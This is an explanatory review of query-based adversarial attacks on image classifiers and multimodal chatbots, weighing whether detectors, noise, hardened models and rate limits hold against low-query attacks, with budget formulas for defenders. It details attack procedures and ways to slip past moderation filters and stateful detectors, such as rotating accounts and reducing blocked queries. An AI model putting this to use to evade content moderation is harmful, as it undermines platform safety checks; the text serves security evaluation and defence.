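# Do defences against query attacks on vision systems hold when the attacker has only a few hundred queries?

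## How query attacks work and what the defences look for

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to a class, such as "tiger cat" or "stop sign", from a fixed list. Most are neural networks, and companies such as Google, Clarifai, Tencent and Baidu sell access to theirs over the internet. The customer uploads a picture and gets back a label, sometimes with a confidence score, but can't see the network's structure or weights. Websites use these services to screen uploaded photographs, and similar networks read number plates and traffic signs.

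Researchers have known since 2013 that changing an image's pixel values so slightly that a person would hardly notice can make these networks return the wrong label. A picture altered in this way is an *adversarial image*. Anyone who holds the network's weights can compute the change from the gradient, which measures how each pixel affects the scores. Researchers call this a white-box attack. An outsider who sees only what a customer sees can still find such a change by sending altered pictures and learning from the answers. This is a query attack, and the number of queries it needs has fallen greatly since 2017.

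### Terms

A *query* is one input sent to the model, together with the model's answer. The *query budget* is the maximum number of queries a test allows the attacker per adversarial image.

The *perturbation limit* caps how far the altered image may stray from the original. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, give the usual formal version. The classifier computes a score f_k(x) for every class k and answers with the class that scores highest. If y is the correct class of the image x, an altered image x̂ is adversarial when

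the highest-scoring class of x̂ is not y, and ‖x̂ − x‖ ≤ ε.

Under the L-infinity norm, ‖x̂ − x‖ is the largest change to any one pixel value. When pixel values run from 0 to 1, common limits are 8/255 on CIFAR-10, a dataset of 32-by-32-pixel images in ten classes, and 0.05 on ImageNet, a dataset of photographs in 1,000 classes. A limit of 0.05 lets each colour value change by about 13 steps on the usual scale of 0 to 255. Some attacks instead use the L2 norm, the square root of the summed squared changes, which allows large changes to a few pixels if the rest barely change.

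An *untargeted* attack succeeds with any wrong label, while a *targeted* attack has to produce a wrong label the attacker has chosen, which takes more queries. *HopSkipJumpAttack* (Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, 2019) fooled CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 classifiers on 70% to 90% of images with at most 1,000 queries and an average change of 4 steps per pixel. The targeted version took 2,000 to 5,000 queries.

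The *attack success rate* is the share of test images for which the attack finds an adversarial image within its budget. Papers usually report it with the mean and median number of queries, both computed over the successful attacks only. These figures can mislead, because an attack that succeeds only on easy images will have a low mean. Andriushchenko and colleagues' results show the problem. Under an L2 limit, against the widely used network ResNet-50, their attack averaged 616 queries and an older attack, SimBA, averaged 582, but SimBA failed on 12.7% of the images and theirs on 0.7%. On the images where every attack in the comparison succeeded, theirs averaged 287 queries and SimBA averaged 563.

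The attacks available to an outsider depend on what the service returns. A *score-based* attack uses the model's confidence scores. A *hard-label* attack uses only the top predicted label, so the attacker learns which side of the decision boundary an image falls on but not how close it is to that boundary. Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, argued that the hard-label setting matters most in practice because deployed systems rarely reveal scores. However, Bhagoji, He and colleagues (2018), in *Practical Black-box Attacks on Deep Neural Networks using Efficient Query Mechanisms*, pointed to commercial services that did return scores, and attacked one.

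In a *transfer* attack, the attacker prepares the adversarial image on their own model, then tries it on the target with few or no queries. This works because networks trained on similar pictures tend to make similar mistakes. It works less well when the two models differ in design or in the kind of pictures they handle. Some attacks combine settings. *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors* (Ma, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses gradients from the attacker's own models to steer a hard-label search on the target, which saves queries.

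### A generic attack, step by step

Take a photograph that the classifier correctly labels "tiger cat", and an untargeted attacker who can read the scores. Square Attack is close to the simplest version that works well:

1. The attacker sends a first altered copy. Thin vertical stripes cover the whole picture, each shifting the colours up or down by the full amount that the limit allows. Networks built from convolutional filters are especially sensitive to this pattern.
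2. From the returned scores the attacker computes a margin: the score for "tiger cat" minus the highest score of any other class. While the margin is positive, the label stands.
3. The attacker picks a square at a random position, changes the colour shift inside it, and sends the new copy.
4. If the margin has dropped, the attacker keeps the change. If not, the attacker throws it away and returns to the best copy so far.
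5. Steps 3 and 4 repeat, with smaller squares as time goes on, until the margin falls below zero or the budget runs out.

Every copy stays within the perturbation limit, so the first one that changes the label is a finished adversarial image. Sometimes the stripes alone are enough to change it. Against VGG-16-BN, an ImageNet network, the median successful attack took one query.

Without scores, the attacker has no margin to follow. Most hard-label attacks instead start with a picture that the model already gets wrong, such as the photograph buried in random noise, and move it back towards the original while keeping the wrong label. HopSkipJump does this in rounds. It first runs a binary search between the original and the noisy picture to find a point just on the wrong side of the boundary between the two labels. It then sends the model copies of the picture at that point, each with a tiny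 random change, and adds up the changes, counting those that kept the wrong label as positive and the others as negative. The sum points roughly straight into the wrong class. The attack takes a step in that direction, searches back towards the original again, and repeats the process until the picture is close enough to the original to pass as unaltered.

Both procedures send many near-duplicate queries. In the score-based loop, every query lies within ε of the same photograph, so no two queries can differ by more than 2ε at any pixel, which is 16/255 when the limit is 8/255. Successive queries are even more alike. On a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, Square Attack's first squares are about 50 pixels wide and cover 5% of the picture, so each new query matches the current best copy exactly over the other 95%. HopSkipJump's first batch contains 100 copies of one boundary picture, each changed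 by an amount far too small to see.

Ordinary customers seldom send many look-alike images, and Li, Shan and colleagues built the detector in *Blacklight* on that observation. But how much there is to detect depends on the length of the attack. An attack of 100,000 queries leaves a very large number of look-alikes, one of 20 queries leaves at most 20, and a pure transfer attack may send the target only one image.

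### How the query counts fell

The first attacks of this kind tried to estimate the gradient by measurement. *ZOO* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) calculates how many queries this takes for Inception-v3, a network whose input is a picture of 299 by 299 pixels in three colours, or 268,203 values. Estimating the effect of each value takes two queries, one with the value nudged up and one with it nudged down, so a complete gradient takes 536,406 queries, and an attack may need hundreds of gradients. ZOO reduced the number of queries by searching for a coarse noise pattern of 32 by 32 pixels, which it then enlarged, and by updating only 128 values at a time. Even so, in one deliberately hard targeted case, where the network had to label a bagel as a grand piano, the attack first succeeded at step 15,227, after about 3.9 million queries.

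Later that year Brendel and colleagues published the Boundary Attack, the first effective hard-label attack on networks of this size. It takes small random steps along the decision boundary and keeps only those that leave the image misclassified. Bhagoji and colleagues returned to estimating gradients, but did so for groups of pixels, which reduced an iterated attack on small images to about 8,000 queries. An earlier method that searched for influential pixels one neighbourhood at a time had needed 75,000.

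HopSkipJump (2019) uses the answers from rejected steps, which the Boundary Attack discarded, because they also carry information about where the boundary runs. It is weak at small budgets because its first batch alone takes 100 queries, so an attacker with only 100 cannot finish one round. Several later hard-label attacks therefore drop the gradient estimate. *SurFree* (2020) uses the geometry of the boundary to choose which directions to try. *ADBA* (2024) belongs to a line of attacks that push every pixel value up or down by the same amount and search over the pattern of ups and downs, flipping whole blocks at once. It saves queries by comparing two candidate patterns directly, whereas its predecessor RayS measured the exact distance to the boundary for each pattern.

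*Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces DPAttack, which improves the starting point by deriving a first pattern from the photograph's own mix of coarse and fine detail, without using any queries. It then flips patches that follow the shapes in that pattern. *Reinforcement Learning Inspired Black-box Adversarial Attacks for Computer Vision* (Krone, Hoemann and Hallerbach, 2026) introduces RIBA, a score-based method that trains a very small network during the attack to predict which changes will lower the margin, so that most of the trial and error happens on the attacker's own machine.

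| Year | Attack | Answer used | Queries per image | What the count measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | ZOO | Scores | Up to 384,000 | ImageNet, untargeted; 88.9% success |
| 2017 | Boundary Attack | Label | 1,200,000 | ImageNet, untargeted; until the search stops improving |
| 2018 | Gradient estimation (Bhagoji and colleagues) | Scores | About 200 | Clarifai's moderation models; 95.2% success on the images chosen |
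| 2019 | HopSkipJump | Label | 1,000 | CIFAR-10, untargeted; about 70% of images within 8/255 |
| 2019 | Square Attack | Scores | Mean 73, median 11 | ImageNet (ResNet-50), untargeted, limit 0.05 |
| 2026 | DPAttack | Label | 50 | ImageNet (ResNet-50), untargeted, limit 0.05; 55% success |
| 2026 | RIBA | Scores | Mean 107, median 50 | CIFAR-10, untargeted, limit 8/255 |

The query counts in the table measure different tasks, so the ten-thousand-fold drop is not a like-for-like comparison. The Boundary Attack used 1.2 million queries to find the smallest change it could, and Brendel and colleagues say that it needed far fewer to find a change that was merely imperceptible. Square Attack and its successors stop at the first successful image within a fixed limit on the change, which is easier. Chen and colleagues made a fairer comparison by running HopSkipJump and the Boundary Attack on the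 same task. The Boundary Attack needed 20,000 queries to match the success rate that HopSkipJump reached after 1,000.

The number of queries needed also fell unevenly. Bhagoji and colleagues fooled a commercial service with about 200 queries in 2018. For score-based attacks on undefended networks, the median was already below 100 in 2019 and has changed little since. Krone and colleagues compared Square Attack, from 2019, with the newer RIBA. RIBA had the lower median on CIFAR-10 (50 queries against 67) and on a transformer, a newer type of network (79 against 102), but Square Attack had the lower median on Inception-v3 (31 against 66).

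The recent gains are mostly in the hard-label setting. With 100 queries per image on ResNet-50, Liu and colleagues measured 15% success for HopSkipJump and 66% for DPAttack, and they report needing only 10 to 20 queries against four commercial labelling services. But hard-label attacks that look for the smallest possible L2 change still need many queries. In *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks*, Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2025) describe the number as "prohibitive" and a major obstacle to practical use.

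### Four families of defence

**Stateful detectors.** A stateful detector stores past queries and flags new ones that resemble them or fit an attack pattern. Early designs kept a separate record for each account, while Blacklight compares each query with those from all accounts. Li and colleagues wrote in 2022 that a successful attack generally takes between 1,000 and 1,000,000 queries. They had targeted attacks in mind, for which that range is more reasonable. For untargeted attacks, Square Attack had reported a median of 11 queries more than two years earlier. Li and colleagues also tested Blacklight against hypothetical attacks several orders of magnitude more efficient than those that existed at the time.

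**Noise and altered scores.** The defender makes the answers less useful, for example by adding randomness to the input or the network, or by changing the scores before returning them. In the loop above, the attacker keeps a change when the margin drops. If random variation in the margin is larger than the true effect of one square, the attacker will often keep useless changes and discard good ones. Brendel and colleagues remarked in 2017 that randomness inside the model severely hampers score-based attacks, and expected hard-label attacks to withstand it better. The extreme case is to return no scores, which leaves the attacker with hard-label methods. Some services already do this because of privacy or limited computing power.

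**Hardened models.** In adversarial training, the defender trains the network on adversarial images along with ordinary ones, so that it labels altered images correctly. This defence does not depend on detecting the attacker. It aims to leave few adversarial images within the limit to find, however many queries the attacker has. Results vary greatly with the training. Bhagoji and colleagues beat some early hardened models on more than 70% of images. Krone and colleagues attacked a recent one with up to 10,000 queries per image and succeeded on 18% of 100 images, the same rate as a strong white-box attack given the same number of steps.

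**Limits on queries or accounts.** A service can cap how fast a customer may send pictures, or close suspicious accounts. Chen and colleagues mention in the HopSkipJump paper that Google's vision service allowed 1,800 requests a minute in 2019. At that rate the Boundary Attack's 1.2 million queries would take about eleven hours, HopSkipJump's 1,000 about half a minute, and a 50-query attack less than two seconds. Closing accounts does not help much if the attacker has spares. In an example from Li and colleagues, an attacker facing a detector that bans accounts moved to a new account after each ban, and the model answered 322 of the 328 queries.

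## The claim that small query budgets defeat these defences

The strongest form of the claim is that researchers built these defences when a successful attack took thousands of queries, and that they work only against long attacks. A detector has to gather suspicious queries, fees have to add up, and a rate limit has to delay the attacker for weeks. Attacks now finish within a few hundred queries, and some within ten, before the defence has any effect. On this view, a good result in a 10,000-query test doesn't show how safe the system is today.

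### Who makes the claim

Most papers on low-query attacks give practical reasons in their introductions for using fewer queries, rather than claiming that small budgets defeat defences. Shukla, Sahu and colleagues (2020), in *Simple and Efficient Hard Label Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, noticed that papers on "query-limited" attacks still allowed 10,000 or 100,000 queries, and asked whether an attack could work with fewer than 1,000, because a real attacker is very unlikely to have unlimited access. *SurFree* gives much the same reason and cites Microsoft's price list for its face-recognition service. Park, Miller and McLaughlin (2024), in *Hard-label based Small Query Black-box Adversarial Attack*, aimed for budgets of 100 and 250 queries because they considered the usual counts impractical, and *STROKE* (2026) mentions delay, price and possible rate limits. These reasons suggest that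 fees and caps won't stop an efficient attack, but Shukla, Park and their colleagues don't argue that detectors, noise or hardened models fail at small budgets, and neither does *SurFree*.

Liu and colleagues come closer to supporting the claim, since they report that Blacklight detected none of their low-query attacks. But they attribute this to the variety of their queries rather than their small number. If they are right, a long attack with equally varied queries would also evade Blacklight.

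People who build or test detectors make this claim most plainly. Li and colleagues list cutting the number of queries as one of three ways to evade Blacklight, because each query is another chance of a match. In *On Evaluating Stateful Defence Models against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, Ali, Azad and colleagues point out that researchers usually give an attack 10,000 queries, but a good detector would flag most of them, so the attacker has to use fewer. They gave their own attack a budget of 700 queries.

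The premise that researchers designed the defences with long attacks in mind has better support. The Blacklight paper assumes that attacks take 1,000 to 1,000,000 queries, and its own measurements fit that range. Li and colleagues ran eight targeted attacks on four undefended image classifiers, and the lowest average was 1,009 queries overall and 8,783 on ImageNet. However, even for targeted attacks, the range was already wrong in some cases in the year the paper came out. *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search* (2022) reports over 90% targeted success with an average of three queries per image, for an attacker who prepares the images on a collection of their own models. Researchers have continued to test with very long attacks. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) evaluates a detector against attacks that may use up to 50,000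 queries and need 20,000 to 35,000 when there is no defence.

A detector may still work when an attack is shorter than its designers assumed. Blacklight needs only one close match between a new query and an old one to detect an attack. When Li and colleagues thinned recorded attacks to 500, 100 and 50 queries, Blacklight still detected every attack of four kinds and 89% of the Boundary Attacks.

### Why a smaller budget does not help by itself

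Suppose an attacker runs one particular attack on one particular defended model. For each test image, let T be the number of queries after which the attack first has a successful adversarial image, with T infinite if it never gets one. The attack succeeds within a budget of B queries exactly when T ≤ B, so its success rate at that budget is

S(B) = the share of test images with T ≤ B.

Any image on which this attack succeeds within 300 queries also counts as a success within 10,000, so the attack's success rate at 300 queries can't be higher than its rate at 10,000. If a defence holds this attack to 5% success at 10,000 queries, it holds the same attack to 5% or less at 300.

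The argument holds only if the attack keeps its best result, so that later queries can't undo an earlier success. The attack, the defence and the definition of success must also be the same at both budgets. An attack that takes bolder steps because it has only 300 queries is a different attack from one planned for 10,000, and could do better at 300.

Detection rates don't carry over in this way from long tests to short attacks. A detector that flags every attack within 10,000 queries might flag hardly any within 300. The number of attacks that succeeded in a long test is therefore a safer guide to short attacks than a "100% detected" result, unless the paper also reports the number of queries to first detection.

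The guarantee is also rather weak. When Blacklight rejected the queries it flagged, none of the eight attacks succeeded within 100,000 queries, so none would have succeeded within 300. But the attacks averaged at least 1,009 queries each on undefended models, so most would probably have failed at 300 anyway. The test therefore provides little evidence about whether Blacklight would stop an attack that normally finishes in 50 queries.

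### How the claim can still be true

The guarantee no longer holds once the attacker switches to a more efficient attack. A defender who had tested only with HopSkipJump, for example, would badly underestimate what Liu and colleagues' DPAttack can do with 100 queries. *VisualJevBench* (2026) describes a newer attack that averages only 7.2 queries per image against models that return a decision with a probability, a score or a box around an object. The paper also tests six defences, and its safety filters stopped fewer than 9% of the successful attacks. But all six filter, compress or resize one image at a time, so the result doesn't show how well detectors that compare queries would work.

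Panebianco et al. (2025), in *How stealthy is stealthy?*, found that Square Attack and a version of SimBA needed the fewest queries of the attacks they compared, but produced images that were easy to detect. A service that checks each image individually might therefore catch an attack that uses too few queries to trigger its query detector.

A short attack may also end before the defence has enough evidence to detect it. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) introduced stateful detection, using a detector that measures the average similarity between a new query and its nearest neighbours among the same account's earlier queries. In Li and colleagues' tests, this detector let through about 52 queries before it flagged an account, and another early detector, PRADA, let through about 111. A 50-query attack would be over before either flagged the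 account. A more recent detector, GWAD, uses patterns in how successive queries change, and its designers found that a history of 256 queries was best for recognising the type of attack. Ali and colleagues filled that history before their attack began, which favoured the defence. If the history starts empty, most of it is still unfilled when a 50-query attack ends.

A detector that acts sooner usually raises more false alarms. Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023) analyse this trade-off formally in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*. *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) argues against flagging a query because of one close match, since harmless pictures sometimes resemble each other, and proposes a detector that examines groups of related queries. The detector in *AdvQDet* (2024) relies on the single most similar earlier query and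 acts after about three queries. When Ali and colleagues tested it on ordinary photographs of traffic signs, it raised false alarms on 99.5% of the pictures of an 80 speed-limit sign at one threshold and on 73% at a stricter one.

A small query budget gives detectors fewer similar queries to find, but those queries still resemble each other. It therefore weakens detectors that need a long query history much more than those that act on a single match.

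Defences that rely on cost or delay weaken in direct proportion as the number of queries falls. In *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026), an attack on chatbots that accept images uses 121 queries per image, which cost about $0.15 at $0.00127 per query to GPT-5. At the same price, 10,000 queries would cost $12.70, and the 1.2 million that the Boundary Attack used in 2017 would cost about $1,500. *Breaking High Confidence* (2026), on impersonating people to a commercial face-recognition service, reports fees of about $0.10 per attack, after a preparation step that costs about the same.

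The delay these defences impose also shrinks when an attack needs fewer queries. Blacklight has to clear its memory periodically, so an attacker can stop when a query is rejected and resume after the next reset. With one reset a day, Li and colleagues calculated that the fastest attack in their test, HopSkipJump on CIFAR-10, would take 1,092 days, which they considered impractical. The same attack averaged 1,205 queries on the undefended model, so its rate against Blacklight was roughly one query a day. At that rate, an attack that needs 50 queries would take about six and a half weeks. Query Provenance Analysis estimates that an attack on its detector, which also resets daily, would take 333 days. That detector lets through an average of 17.8 queries of a Square Attack before the first detection, so at that number per day an attack that needs 40 queries would take three days.

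Query caps have the same weakness if the defender chose them with long attacks in mind. A limit of 1,000 queries per account per day would stretch the Boundary Attack to more than three years, but would allow twenty 50-query attacks every day. However, a short attack can be easier to handle for a detector that stores only recent queries. If the attacker sends all 50 queries in one afternoon, a detector that stores the past 24 hours of queries has the whole attack on record.

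### Queries needed against queries answered

All of these cases come down to two numbers. Let n be the number of answers that the attack needs for a given image, and let a be the number that the attacker gets before the defence acts. If the defence then cuts the attacker off, the attack succeeds when

n ≤ a.

Li and colleagues plotted this comparison for an attacker who changes accounts after each ban. The number of answers the attacker gets climbs to what the attack needs with the two older detectors but stays near zero with Blacklight.

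The next table applies the comparison to three hypothetical detectors and three hypothetical attacks. Where the detector stops the attack, the table also gives the number of accounts the attacker would need if the detector kept a separate record for each account. If the detector instead pooled all accounts but cleared its memory every day, the attacker would need that many days.

| Detector acts after | Attack needs 40 answers | Attack needs 300 answers | Attack needs 5,000 answers |
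|---|---|---|---|
| 5 answers | Stopped (8 accounts) | Stopped (60 accounts) | Stopped (1,000 accounts) |
| 50 answers | Succeeds | Stopped (6 accounts) | Stopped (100 accounts) |
| 250 answers | Succeeds | Stopped (2 accounts) | Stopped (20 accounts) |

For an attacker with a single account, reducing the number of queries from 5,000 to 300 changes none of the three results, but reducing it from 300 to 40 changes two. The result depends on whether n is below a for the detector in question, so "a few hundred queries" has no special significance. An attacker with spare accounts benefits from every reduction, because fewer queries require fewer accounts.

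Because n varies from image to image, a defender should compare a with the whole spread of values rather than the average. Square Attack on ResNet-50 needed a mean of 73 queries but a median of 11, so a detector that acts after 50 queries would be too late for more than half of the successful attacks, even though 50 is below the mean. Some images need only one query, and no detector that works by comparing queries can stop those attacks. Ali and colleagues ran the standard Square Attack against AdvQDet and succeeded on 4.5% of images, every time with the first query. They attributed this to the classifier, not the detector.

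Some detectors reject suspicious queries one at a time and leave the account open, so a has to include every answer the attacker gets over the whole budget. Blacklight flagged 98.7% of HopSkipJump's queries on ImageNet, which leaves about 13 answers per 1,000 queries. At that rate, an attacker limited to 300 queries would get about four answers. Getting 40 would take roughly 3,000 queries, and an attacker who needed 40 useful answers would have to send more if some were no use. A firm cap on queries therefore makes this kind of detector considerably stronger.

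Adding noise and hardening the model don't stop the attacker from sending queries, so they have to work by raising n, the number of queries the attack needs. With noise, the attacker may need to repeat queries to find out which changes helped. If hardening leaves an image with no adversarial version within the perturbation limit, n is infinite.

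## Estimating how many queries an attacker can make

If hardening a model raises the number of queries an attack needs to 2,000, it stops an attacker who can make 500 queries but not one who can make 5,000. Published tests rarely estimate how many queries an attacker can make. Krone and colleagues stop their attacks at 10,000 queries because that is common practice. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, allow 1,000 queries of the kind that can get a user penalised, reasoning that larger budgets are probably not viable against any system that monitors queries. A defender can usually make a better estimate than either, because the defender knows the service's prices, limits and penalties.

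Official guidance recommends limits without saying how large they should be. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020) is a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems and measures against them. One measure, as reproduced in CIRCL's *MITRE ATLAS Course of Action*, is to limit both the total number of queries and the rate at which a user can send them. The advice gives no figure, and it refers to a single user even though one attacker may use several accounts.

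The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) lists "query access" among six attacker capabilities in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. It calls black-box attacks the most practical kind because they need only the interface that ordinary customers use. It considers adversarial training, certified methods and formal verification the most promising defences against adversarial images. All three concern the model rather than access to it.

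### A procedure

A defender can work through these questions in order:

1. **What does each answer reveal?** The service may return scores, a label, or only a yes or no. Indirect answers count too: if an uploaded photograph appears on the site, its owner knows that the filter passed it.
2. **Can the attacker get a copy of the model?** If so, the attacker can send queries to the copy, and limits on the service will not restrict them.
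3. **What does a query cost**, and how many are free?
4. **How fast can one account send queries, and for how long is the image useful?** An image for a one-day advertising campaign gives the attacker a day. An image that gets a banned product past a filter may be worth months of work.
5. **How many accounts can the attacker get?** This is usually the hardest number to estimate, so it makes sense to repeat the calculation for one, ten and a hundred.
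6. **Does the service punish some queries?** A moderation service may close an account after several forbidden uploads.

The answers to questions 3 to 6 give a rough budget for one adversarial image:

B = the smallest of k·r·t, k·F + M/p, and k·v/s.

Here k is the number of accounts, r is the most queries one account can send per day, and t is the number of days the image stays useful. F is the number of free queries per account, M is the money available for further queries, and p is the price of each. An account survives until it has made v punishable queries, and s is the share of the attack's queries that are punishable. A term drops out if the service doesn't impose that term's limit. An attacker who needs many images must divide the money and accounts among those images.

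An attacker might have three accounts, two days and one dollar. The service allows 1,000 queries per account per day, gives each account 100 free queries, and charges $0.002 for each one after that. The rate limit allows 6,000 queries, but the free queries and the dollar cover only 800, so the attacker can make 800. If the service also closes an account after ten punishable queries, and half of the attack's queries are punishable, the attacker can make only 60.

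### Price rarely sets the limit

*Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* estimates the price per query for GPT-5 and two other commercial chatbots. The next table applies all three prices to larger budgets.

| Model | Price per query | 121 queries | 300 queries | 10,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | $0.00127 | $0.15 | $0.38 | $12.70 |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash | $0.00171 | $0.21 | $0.51 | $17.10 |
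| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | $0.00176 | $0.21 | $0.53 | $17.60 |

At these prices, an attacker who expects to gain $5 from one adversarial image could pay for roughly 2,800 to 3,900 queries and break even. Price alone would keep the attacker below 300 queries only if the image were worth less than about 40 or 50 cents. Failed attempts add a little to the cost. The attack succeeded on 70% of images against Claude Sonnet 4.6, so each success cost about $0.30 rather than $0.21.

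Price matters more to an attacker who needs many images. Ten thousand images would cost between $127,000 and $176,000 at 10,000 queries each, but between $3,800 and $5,300 at 300 queries each, which is within reach of a small business. These prices are for general-purpose chatbots. A dedicated image-labelling service may charge differently, so defenders should put their own price list into the formula, including any free allowance.

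Rate limits that suit paying customers don't restrict attackers much. At Google's 2019 limit of 1,800 requests a minute, 10,000 queries would take under six minutes.

### When some queries cost more than others

A price list treats all queries alike, but a moderation system doesn't. If a user uploads a holiday photograph, the platform publishes it. If the user uploads a forbidden picture and the classifier recognises it, the platform blocks it and may suspend the account. Debenedetti and colleagues call the second kind a "flagged" query. The term *blocked query* is clearer here, because the classifier has simply recognised the content, and no stateful detector needs to be involved. They write the attacker's cost as

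cost = Q_total · c₀ + Q_blocked · c_blocked,

where Q_total counts all queries, Q_blocked counts the blocked ones, c₀ is the basic cost of any query, and c_blocked is the extra cost of a blocked one.

Query attacks were a poor fit for such systems because they were designed to reduce only the total number of queries. Debenedetti and colleagues ran several hard-label attacks on an ImageNet classifier and counted a query as blocked whenever the classifier still gave the original label. At least half of the queries were blocked in every attack. RayS, which used the fewest queries, had 244 of its 328 blocked. Score-based attacks would do worse, because they usually start from the original picture and move away from it, so every query would be blocked until the attack succeeds.

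Hard-label attacks repeatedly search for the decision boundary, and an attacker can have fewer queries blocked during a search by making more queries in total. Suppose there are 10,000 possible positions between an accepted picture and the forbidden original. A binary search takes about 14 queries, and the classifier blocks about half of them. Moving one position at a time from the accepted side can take up to 10,000 queries, but only the last is blocked. Taking large steps and then small ones takes at most about 200 queries, two of which are blocked.

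Debenedetti and colleagues modified existing attacks to make fewer blocked queries in exchange for more accepted ones. Their version of RayS needed between 103 and 181 blocked queries to reach a median change of 8/255 on three classification tasks, less than half as many as the original. The full step-by-step search made two to three and a half times as many accepted queries. On ImageNet, a compromise version cut blocked queries by a factor of 1.77 and made 8% fewer accepted queries than the original. The trade was much worse for attacks under an L2 limit, where the versions with the fewest blocked queries made 350 to 1,420 times as many queries in total. Debenedetti and colleagues doubt that these versions would be practical.

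They also attacked a commercial nudity detector, using 200 ImageNet pictures that another classifier had labelled unsuitable with high confidence. The detector rated each picture from 1 to 5, and they counted a 4 or 5 as blocked.

| Attack on the commercial detector | Total queries | Blocked queries | Accounts needed at 7 blocked queries each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original RayS | 225 | 172 | 25 |
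| RayS with fewer blocked queries | 311 | 79 | 12 |

Both rows give the number of queries at which the median change fell to 32/255. That is four times the usual 8/255 and visible to a person, although the pictures kept their content. Attacking a real service is harder partly because it accepts only whole colour steps, while many attacks rely on smaller differences. Query counts from laboratory tests may therefore be too low for real services.

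The number of accounts is calculated, not measured, because the detector charged the same for every query and imposed no penalties. The calculation uses Meta's published policy as of October 2023, under which seven violations led to a one-day restriction and ten to a 30-day restriction. If the attacker used each account up to its tenth violation, the two attacks would need 18 and 8 accounts.

Debenedetti and colleagues estimated from Facebook's and Twitter's published limits that a blocked query costs an attacker 1,000 to 10,000 times as much as an accepted one, assuming that making new accounts is the main expense and that the attack may take a few days. In *Rewriting the Budget*, Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2025) object to treating accepted queries as free. They note that an account on X can make 2,400 posts a day and loses access after roughly five to ten violations.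 One of the earlier attacks, a modified HopSkipJump, makes about a million accepted queries for every hundred blocked ones. The blocked queries would use up ten accounts, while the accepted ones would take about 400 accounts if the attacker opened a new one each time the daily limit ran out, or more than a year on a single account.

X's figures also allow a direct estimate of the ratio. If an attacker wants to finish within a day, a blocked query uses up a tenth of an account and an accepted one uses up 1/2,400, so the ratio is 240. If the attacker has four days, it is 960, close to the lower end of Debenedetti and colleagues' range.

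Salmani and colleagues adapted four hard-label attacks to work with any such ratio. The adapted attacks take smaller steps towards the forbidden picture as the ratio rises, and they move the random test pictures further onto the accepted side. Each attack was given a fixed query limit, in which a blocked query counted for more than an accepted one, and was scored by how small a change it could find on ImageNet pictures. When a blocked query counted as two accepted ones, the new versions were barely better, and one was slightly worse. At a ratio of 1,000 and a limit of 250,000, which allows at most 250 blocked queries, the adaptations reduced the median L2 change from 23.7 to 12.3 for HopSkipJump, from 17.5 to 7.6 for SurFree and from 10.8 to 5.8 for GeoDA.

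That test resembles the situation of an attacker with a few hundred queries, since an ordinary attack with half its queries blocked would get about 500 in total. A defender who tests a moderation system only against attacks designed to save total queries will therefore overestimate its safety. Debenedetti and colleagues recommend reporting both counts, so that operators can weigh the two for their own system.

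### When the attacker has a copy

None of these limits apply to queries that the service never receives, such as those an attacker runs on a model that ships inside a phone app or a camera. Much the same is true when an operator uses a publicly released classifier, because an attacker can download it too.

An attacker can also succeed by querying an approximate substitute for the target. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* compares two versions of its attack. One sends 121 queries per image to the target. The other sends them to Qwen3-VL, an openly available model running on the attacker's own computer, and sends the target nothing until the image is finished. The first version succeeded on 97% of images against GPT-5, 85% against Gemini-3.5-Flash and 70% against Claude Sonnet 4.6. The second succeeded on 93%, 81% and 64%. Blocking every exploratory query to the target would have reduced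 the attacker's success rate by only four to six percentage points.

The result depends on a generous perturbation limit of 16/255. At 8/255, the success rates of the version that queries the target fell to 82%, 46% and 5%. The result also concerns models that describe a picture in words, and the test counted an attack as successful when the description was similar enough to that of a chosen target picture. An attacker may find it harder to get a good substitute for a specialised classifier with private training data.

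Attackers could try to train a substitute model on the target's answers. Debenedetti and colleagues point out that, against a moderation service, this brings the same penalties as a direct attack, because the training set has to include forbidden pictures that the target recognises. They did not measure how many of these pictures an attacker would need.

### What real attackers do

The query counts in these papers come from researchers. Debenedetti and colleagues reviewed earlier work on real systems and found that attacks on malware detectors, copyright filters and online content blockers either assumed full access to the model or relied on transfer. Researchers had tried hard-label query attacks on a few commercial services, but those services were open to queries and didn't appear to monitor them for forbidden content. Some of these tests used only three to five images because of the fees.

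This is weak evidence about criminals, but it does suggest that someone attacking a monitored system might well prefer a method that needs few or no queries. Apruzzese and colleagues put the point more strongly in the title of their 2022 paper on the gap between research and practice in this field, *"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients"*. An attacker may also use a much cruder method, such as cropping or blurring a picture until the filter lets it through.

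The formula therefore estimates how many queries an attacker could make, and many attackers will make fewer. That is the right quantity for a security test, but a budget of 400 queries is not a forecast that someone will send 400. An operator with logs of past abuse has better evidence than any of these papers and should use it to check the estimate, particularly the number of accounts.

### Three example budgets

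Suppose a photo-moderation service closes an account after ten blocked uploads, allows 2,400 uploads a day and charges nothing. The attacker would then lose the account well before reaching the daily cap. In the test on the commercial detector, the classifier blocked 76% of the original RayS attack's queries and 25% of the modified attack's. At those rates, one account would last for about 13 queries with the original attack and 39 with the modified one, and ten accounts would last for about 130 and 390.

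The original attack needed 225 queries to reach its target on half the images, but it would fall short with ten accounts. The modified attack needed 311 and would succeed with ten accounts. A limit on total queries alone would therefore have ranked the two attacks in the wrong order. A reasonable test budget for this platform is 100 blocked queries and 400 in total, with a second test at ten times those figures if accounts are cheap to buy. To reach 10,000 queries, the modified attack would need about 250 accounts.

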